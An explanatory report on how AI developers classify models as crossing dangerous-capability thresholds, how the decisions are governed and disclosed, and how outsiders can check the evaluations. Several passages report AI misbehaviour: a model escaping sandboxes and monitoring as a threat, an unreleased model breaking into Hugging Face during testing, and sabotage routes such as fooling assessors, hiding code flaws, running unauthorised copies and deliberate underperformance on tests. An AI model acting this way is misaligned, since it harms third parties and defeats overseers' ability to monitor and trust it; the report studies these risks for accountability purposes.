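# How AI developers explain their decisions to classify models as dangerous or safe, and what outsiders can verify

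## How developers classify models by risk, and why outsiders want the reasoning

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Many developers have therefore published safety frameworks, policies in which they set risk thresholds and commit to certain steps when a model crosses one. A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection against theft. A classification is the developer's decision that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. It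 determines which safeguards apply and sometimes whether the developer releases the model to the public.

The practice is common among large developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The policies began as voluntary promises, but laws in California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some of them.

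### One classification, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure fairly completely, so it can serve as the example. Suppose the company has trained a model that seems unusually good at hacking.

OpenAI sets two risk thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The threshold is based on a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to harm. For High cyber capability, OpenAI worries that automation will multiply the volume of attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also worries that a model that can act alone for long periods might get past its own sandboxes and monitoring,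 which would leave OpenAI without its means of tracking every other risk. OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Developers next run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous. Some are automated, and for these OpenAI picks an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, take more time and people because experts try to provoke harmful behaviour or an outside laboratory runs a study. All of them depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, training or repeated attempts. If testers make too little effort, a capable model can look harmless. OpenAI says it tests a version of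 the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software it has, but still regards the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

Staff put the results of the automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. No test score determines the outcome automatically. OpenAI describes the decision as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes doubts about the tests themselves. When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it may make a precautionary classification and treat the model as if it has. OpenAI did this with its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*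 (2026).

After a positive finding, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that matches each route to harm with the measures against it, gives evidence that the measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, who decide on release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems mostly right. OpenAI does promise to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it chooses case by case, so a reader of the framework cannot know the thresholds in advance.

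When developers release a model, they also publish a system card (some say "model card"), a report of test results and safety findings. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasoning for deploying the model. Some safeguards have to start well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with sandboxes during research, then covers alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use the model, and finally protection against misuse by the public.

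### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were numbered sets of security and deployment standards. A model needed a higher set once it reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February of that year, no longer ties the thresholds to numbered levels. For each threshold, it instead lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if one careful company paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. ASL-3 remains as the name of a package of protections, including filters against weapons-related requests and controls against theft of the model.

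As an industry-wide standard, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This is close to what engineers in other fields call a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds mitigations. In a post updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

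| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and version | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Threshold system | High and Critical | Separate capability thresholds; ASL-3 remains as a set of protections | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains |
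| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Severe risks in several domains, one of which joins misalignment with machine-learning research |
| Consequence of crossing | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Anthropic's own planned protections, plus recommendations to the industry | Mitigations in proportion to the severity of the risk |

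The companies' risk levels are not equivalent. OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are roughly comparable, because both concern help to people with basic technical training. For automated research, the companies use different measures. OpenAI's High level is a model that gives every researcher the equivalent of a good mid-career engineering assistant, while Anthropic's threshold requires either replacing the company's entire research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. Describing a model as "below the threshold" therefore means little without the company's name and the policy version.

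OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the three, and part of it is out of date. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. But on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework. It had acknowledged the problem two weeks earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presented this as a coming rewrite. No replacement appears among the posts of October 7 to November 9, 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page, and the 2025 version still seems to be in force. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not replace it. OpenAI (2026) describes that document as an account of how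 its practices fit legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation".

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and may decide without it; the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors oversees the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board has the formal power to reverse a decision or order a different course, but its use depends on directors learning enough, soon enough, to want to intervene.

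Anthropic's arrangement has changed with its policy. Under the second version, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together how to classify models. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of its board. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision of April 2026 requires the company to brief the Trust regularly, lets the Trust request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and gives it the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. The revision adds no power for the Trust to reverse a classification.

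Google DeepMind has published less about its decision-makers. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, the company's framework requires a designated internal governance body to approve a written safety case before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the new Tracked Capability Levels but criticises the governance section as thin. It also says the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

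### Why outsiders want the reasoning

Each of the three companies writes its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges the result and bears the consequences if the result is positive, which can be substantial. After finding in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began to monitor every use of the model with tools, and it estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A significant number of research workloads stayed on hold until they could meet stricter security rules.

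An incentive to find a model safe does not prove that anyone acted on it, and in the Astra announcement a company published an expensive finding about its own product. But honest people also misjudge models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Some of the resulting harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in that judgment.

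Classifications also depend more on judgment as models improve. A model that fails every dangerous task is easy to classify convincingly. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a conclusion rests on a subjective assessment, outsiders have little except the developer's reasoning to judge it by.

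Outsiders who ask for transparency may be making any of at least three requests. The first is to know the decision, including which model the developer classified, against which threshold, on what date, and whether the answer was yes, no or "cannot rule it out". A business that wants to connect a model to its own systems may need little more than this. The second is to see the argument for the decision, including the threat model, the tests, the score that would have changed the decision, and the reasons for discounting any contrary results. Readers can then look for gaps in the reasoning. The third and most demanding is to check the evidence, which requires access to test records, details of elicitation, or the model itself, so that someone else can find out whether the reported results are true and complete.

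A developer may meet one of these requests but not another. In October 2024, in a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Its internal report had recorded the limitation, but an outsider who saw only the company's conclusion could not have assessed it.

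Outside bodies can examine the evidence more closely in several roles. A third-party evaluator tests the model. An external reviewer examines the developer's evidence and argument, and may never use the model. An embedded assessor does either job from inside the company, with continuing access to some of its systems and staff. Developers keep much of the control over this access under their current policies. OpenAI, for instance, promises outside testing of capabilities when it judges that a release warrants deeper tests and such testing is "available and feasible".

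### Why developers keep the decision in-house

Developers have reasons to keep these decisions in-house. They know the model best, and only they have its training history, the engineers who can explain an odd result, and the version that rarely refuses, which a serious test of dangerous capabilities needs. They also work fast. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed evaluations that could keep up. A company that will not let its own advisory group delay a decision is unlikely to let outsiders do so.

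Security is the third consideration, and probably the hardest to dismiss. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. Developers deal with this by redacting documents, which means removing information before publishing them. Anthropic redacts sensitive details about its training methods and the organisations it works with. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property, and readers may not be able to tell which of the two a particular redaction protects.

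These reasons are stronger against some of the three requests than others. The need for speed is a reason not to wait for an outsider's approval before release, but a much weaker reason not to publish the argument afterwards. Security justifies keeping dangerous test material from the public, but it does not obviously justify keeping it from a vetted reviewer, and it hardly ever justifies silence about the decision. The developer's knowledge of the model is a reason for it to run tests, but not for it to be the only judge of them. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

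## Finding what a developer has published about a decision

Because developers make these decisions themselves, outsiders have to begin with what the developers publish. Companies often spread the account of one decision over several documents, sometimes published on different days. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical classification on September 1, 2026, but included little of the evidence. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a full system card and a summary, *Safety overview*.

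### The documents to collect

| Document | When it appears | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| System card | With a major release | The classification, the tests behind it, the reasons and the safeguards |
| Addendum or update | With a smaller release | What changed since the parent model's card |
| Framework report (Google DeepMind) | With some major releases | Results for each Critical Capability Level |
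| Launch post | On release day or shortly before | The decision in brief, and its date |
| Risk report (Anthropic) | Every three to six months | Overall risk from all models, including internal ones |
| Safety framework and its change log | At each revision | The wording of the threshold on the day of the decision |

The system card is the main source for most decisions, but the classification may appear late in the document. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the preparedness assessment starts on page 71, so searching for the name of the threshold is quicker than reading in order. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is easier to use because it puts the assessment near the front and, in each risk category, separates the tests OpenAI used for the decision from "additional informational assessments".

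Some of those results are specific enough for readers to question a classification. OpenAI classified both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the lighter Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested them on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. However, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI describes Critical capability as the ability to exploit "many well-protected systems", so a reader can ask how the company reconciled that definition with these results.

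Developers also need to give reasons when they decide that a model has not crossed a threshold, and the most useful reasons identify something the model cannot do. OpenAI wrote that two GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. Readers could then look for such attacks in the next model's results.

Anthropic's reasons often depend on earlier documents, so a reader may need several to follow one decision. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Part of the argument is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. To judge this, a reader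 also needs Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. In that card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the discussion.

A reader also has to know which classifications to expect. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped cyber operations, although OpenAI and Google both treat them as a core risk. Anthropic still runs extensive cyber tests, but it reports them separately from the evaluations its policy requires. A reader who searches an Anthropic card for the equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" in cybersecurity will therefore find test results and safeguards but no threshold decision. Threshold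 names have also changed. The threshold for known weapons used to be called CBRN-3, so a search for that name can miss the current decision.

Developers revise their frameworks, so it helps to save the version that applied on the day of the decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. They argue that without change logs that give reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a change log and a PDF version, and anyone who plans to cite it should keep a dated copy.

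Launch posts are mainly for customers, so they are more useful for finding dates than evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers safety and alignment near the end, just before pricing. Smaller releases may not have a full system card. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which makes most sense when read with the card it amends. It published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to two other models.

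### Six developers compared

Three American developers released new flagship models within days of each other in November 2026, so they can be compared. The table's release dates for that month come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) names the Meta and xAI models among Carbon's competitors. "Unconfirmed" marks an open question, and the company may have published something.

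| Developer and model | Classification stated? | Reasons given? | Test results given? | Report out on release day? | Internal-only models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The card covers internal use of the released models |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 9) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes, in separate risk reports |
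| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 10) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max (November 16) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

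OpenAI's row is the easiest to fill in because its decisions are clear for each model in each category. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the launch date as November 17, and the system card has the same date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the decisions in full. OpenAI classified both models as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. It also classified Astra, but not Sol, as High in AI self-improvement.

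Anthropic also states its decisions and argues for them, but a "yes" in the table does not mean that the argument is good. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 partly because of an exercise in which expert teams used the model and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. Without that number, readers can't tell how far below the threshold the model fell. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's separate decision on automated research.

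A model's release day can be ambiguous, as it was for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Tom's Hardware reports that Google gave cyber defenders access first, with wider availability to follow, and that Google emphasised its work with the US government on testing before release. That testing may well have informed Google's decision, but the public cannot learn from it what Google decided. The natural deadline for a report is the first day that anyone outside the company and its testers can use the model. Otherwise a developer could delay the report by calling the release limited.

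Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a project that turns developers' model cards into trading cards and looks for gaps in their reporting. It covers Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's card for Muse Spark 1.3. It is a convenient way to find out whether a card exists, but readers still need the original for the classification.

Before looking for a decision from Alibaba, a reader should check whether the company has published any thresholds. It was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. A company can publish many safety test results without having a threshold to compare them with, and in that case it has made no classification to check.

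### The late and missing reports of 2025

Three releases in 2025 established that a powerful model could reach the public before its safety report, or without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published a model card on April 16. In the meantime, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had carried out safety tests. That label is a weak excuse, because the public could already use the model. Google published more for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it issued both a model card and a separate report on the model's results under its Frontier Safety Framework.

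OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be none because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This reason has some merit, since a model weaker than one already on the market adds little danger. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and it could have explained that decision in a short document. It now publishes roughly this kind of explanation for smaller models, in addenda and update cards.

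xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its model card on August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at competing companies criticised the delay. The response came from Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who said that xAI had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results until the card appeared. For Grok 4.1, in November 2025, xAI published the card on the day of release.

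Delays of this length matter more now than they did in 2025. When developers replace their best models every couple of months, a card published six weeks late describes a model that customers have already built into their products and that may soon be obsolete. If the card contains a weak argument, there is little time left to act on it.

### Models that only the developer uses

Developers usually publish nothing about a model until they release it, so a model used only inside the company may never have a system card. This is probably the largest gap in what developers disclose. Two of the risks in their frameworks, automated AI research and sabotage by a misaligned model, arise mainly from use inside the company. Staff may also use a model for months before the public can, or use a version with fewer restrictions. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time,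 so Hugging Face could not have read a system card about it.

System cards touch on internal deployment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on it that takes up less than a page (page 7). Mowshowitz found little to remark on in the equivalent section of the GPT-6.2 card, beyond OpenAI's use of controls similar to those for outside customers. Both sections concern models that OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is deploying "externally" that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.

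Anthropic's risk reports, which cover internal models, are the most developed attempt to close the gap. The company produced a report on its safeguards in May 2025, as a forerunner, and made regular risk reports part of its policy in February 2026. The first of these, *Risk Report* (2026), is about a hundred pages long and covers safeguards and security as well as capabilities. For each category of risk, Anthropic gives an overall rating and separates the risk its own models add from the risk if every developer acted as Anthropic does. Without this separation, a company could make a dangerous model look acceptable by pointing to competitors with equally dangerous ones.

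In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

The chapter on sabotage shows that a risk report can contain much more than a threshold decision. It mainly covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the model Anthropic's staff used most, and presents the argument in stages. Anthropic first argues that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training made dangerous goals unlikely. It then reports an alignment assessment that found no consistent dangerous goals. Since a deceptive model might have fooled the assessors, Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to do so, and that it had limited ability to reason in ways staff could not see or to complete long software projects. Finally, Anthropic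 examines eight specific ways the model could cause harm, such as hiding flaws in code to help a later model or running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company. Critics can accept one stage and dispute another, which is hard to do with a bare statement that risk is low. The chapter also has shorter assessments of a version that refuses less and a version for government customers.

Anthropic says it may redact text for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and it withheld one entire appendix of the February report. Under its policy, outside reviewers see all or nearly all of the text, but only in certain circumstances, and the company said in February that its models did not yet require such a review.

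A risk report every three to six months would miss several releases, so Anthropic also has to compare each new model with the last report. According to Mowshowitz, it must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model warrants a comparison. He accepts that this makes the schedule more sensible, but still worries that outside reviews will come too late, and points out that no finding in a risk report automatically stops a release. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers that an advantage because he thinks people write more candidly when an unwelcome finding can't block a launch. He may be right about the incentive, but without an automatic stop, a published risk report is no evidence that anyone had to approve the model.

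The gap was still visible in November 2026, when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate concerned an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 was a variant of Model 3. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was also stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Judging how capable Anthropic's models are therefore requires reading the latest risk report and METR's work as well as the latest card.

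### What the outside ratings measure

Several groups score developers on safety or transparency, and journalists sometimes quote the results as if they were interchangeable. They measure different things.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of the written frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments that others have already made. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, which is the finding most relevant to classifications. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The researchers acknowledge that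 they scored the presence of commitments and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, measures how much a company discloses about its flagship model, including its training data, computing power, use and effects on society. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Readers can learn little about threshold decisions from a high score like IBM's, because a company can be very open about its training data without ever having built a model that comes near a dangerous threshold.

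The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts considers more than 30 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba received a D−. This index comes closest to assessing what companies do, but each grade combines dozens of practices over many months.

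These scores are more useful for deciding what to check in a company's publications than for judging whether it classified a particular model correctly, which they can't settle. A company's decision may be better than its framework, or worse if it misreads a test. If a company scores poorly on defining its risk tolerance, a reader can check whether its latest system card specifies a test result that would have changed the decision. Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34%, for example, refers to a framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

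## Checking the evaluations behind a classification

A system card can contain dozens of test results, and a developer may base its classification on only a few. For each of those, *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports, as scientists do in journal clubs.

Different evaluations can give very different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the practical work. A reader who saw only the writing study would probably overestimate the danger, but could miss how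 much the models already helped with planning if they saw only the laboratory trial.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that biological evaluations can measure a model, a complete system, a set of safeguards, or how much AI changes what people can do, but that none measures biological risk directly (NTI, 2026). Developers therefore have to use test results to argue how risky a model is, and that argument can't be more reliable than the tests.

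### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for judging whether a developer has described its tests well enough for outsiders to assess them. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, then settled on 28 criteria in six groups. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Much of it also applies to tests of hacking or automated research, but it omits some details that matter for human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

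The first group concerns threat relevance. For each test, a developer has to describe the kind of attacker it worries about, the type of weapon, and the AI ability that would help. It must also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" that ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science students score 60%. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than helping with a real experiment, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. The developer should also publish a sample question and answer, with dangerous details redacted, and state whether the question is typical.

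Nine criteria cover how the test was built and graded. Readers need to know how many questions it had and, if the developer used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. They also need the answer format, because multiple choice allows guessing. The developer should give the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key and say who checked it. If experts graded the answers, the developer should say how many there were, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. Many developers now use another AI model as the grader. They should name that model, show its instructions and compare its grades with those of human experts, since researchers have found that AI graders favour answers from their own model family.

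For elicitation, a developer has to identify the model version it tested and explain how it differs from the released one. The developer should also report which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get around them. The last criterion in this group covers everything else that affects performance, including prompts, tools, time limits, the number of attempts and any extra training. A developer that writes only "We used custom fine-tuning" does not get full credit, because a reader cannot tell from that whether the effort was serious.

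In their criteria on performance, McCaslin and colleagues usually ask for both the average and the maximum score, because one dangerous answer may matter more than a hundred harmless ones. A developer should also report a measure of uncertainty, the number of times it ran the test, and the results under other conditions. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets more time and testers keep the best of five answers. If the threshold were 60%, the classification would depend on which set-up the developer used.

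A score also needs a comparison, which the fifth group covers. The natural comparison is with human experts, and the developer should report how many took the test, what they specialised in, how long they had, what tools they could use and whether they were given a reason to try hard. Tired or unpaid experts produce a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and provide another reference point, such as a score that a panel of experts agrees would be worrying.

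Finally, the developer has to interpret the results. It should explain how particular tests support its conclusion, state what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people learn to use it. It should also disclose how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. These last two disclosures are among the few ways an outsider can learn whether anyone had a real chance to object.

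To score a report, a reader gives each criterion half a point if the report meets the criterion's full minimum, one point if it also includes all or most of the further details required, and otherwise nothing. The reader repeats this for every test, but applies the criteria on interpretation once to the whole document. Only information in that document counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in the benchmark's original paper. A developer can still earn credit for details too sensitive to publish if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them.

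McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it earns full marks on every criterion. A high score does not mean that the model is safe or even that the tests are good, since a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test. Some of the 28 criteria also matter more than others to someone checking a classification. Leaving out how the graders were recruited is a small flaw, but a reader can hardly check the decision without knowing what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

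### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so they probably make the industry look better than it is.

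For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by vote. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. Each company's safety team could comment before the scores became final. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well, but this also means the study is not an independent test of whether the criteria are right.

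Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so the researchers counted 23 in total, and fewer for some tests.

| Report and test | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 | 20 |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 | 19 |

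No test in the table meets much more than half of its criteria, even with partial credit. But the companies left out different things. Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from any of the reports and found that, combined, these at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight fully. For example, all three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model solves problems in virology experiments. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse, so each could have improved its report by adding what a competitor had included.

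All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the specific results that would have overturned the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out questions and elicitation methods to avoid helping attackers or competitors. They recommend publishing a redacted sample question and showing the full elicitation methods to an outside body. Secrecy is a weaker reason for not saying which results would have overturned the conclusion, since a developer can usually state what score would be worrying without revealing how to build anything dangerous.

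The researchers also examined how particular omissions could mislead a reader. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When the researchers added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, its lead on the virology test may be exaggerated, because the human experts took a harder version than Gemini did.

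A subtler problem with OpenAI's o3 report was that its virology test scores did not show a real improvement over the older o1. Both models scored 59% on the version OpenAI used, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they have to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.

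Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. The company described the test's subject in general terms but gave no example questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated process.

These findings describe reporting in spring 2025, and the researchers asked for new studies as developers released new models. Some practices have improved. For instance, the GPT-6.2 card separates decisive tests from informative ones, which helps with STREAM's requirement to explain how much weight each test carries. Other groups have also developed standards for outside testing. SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and focus on keeping outside assessments independent and transparent. These principles complement STREAM but do not replace its questions about individual tests.

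### Signs of a weak test

Poor elicitation, refusals, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance make a model look less capable than it is, while leaked answers and cheating make it look more capable. When a developer concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold, the errors that lower scores are therefore the most important ones to check for.

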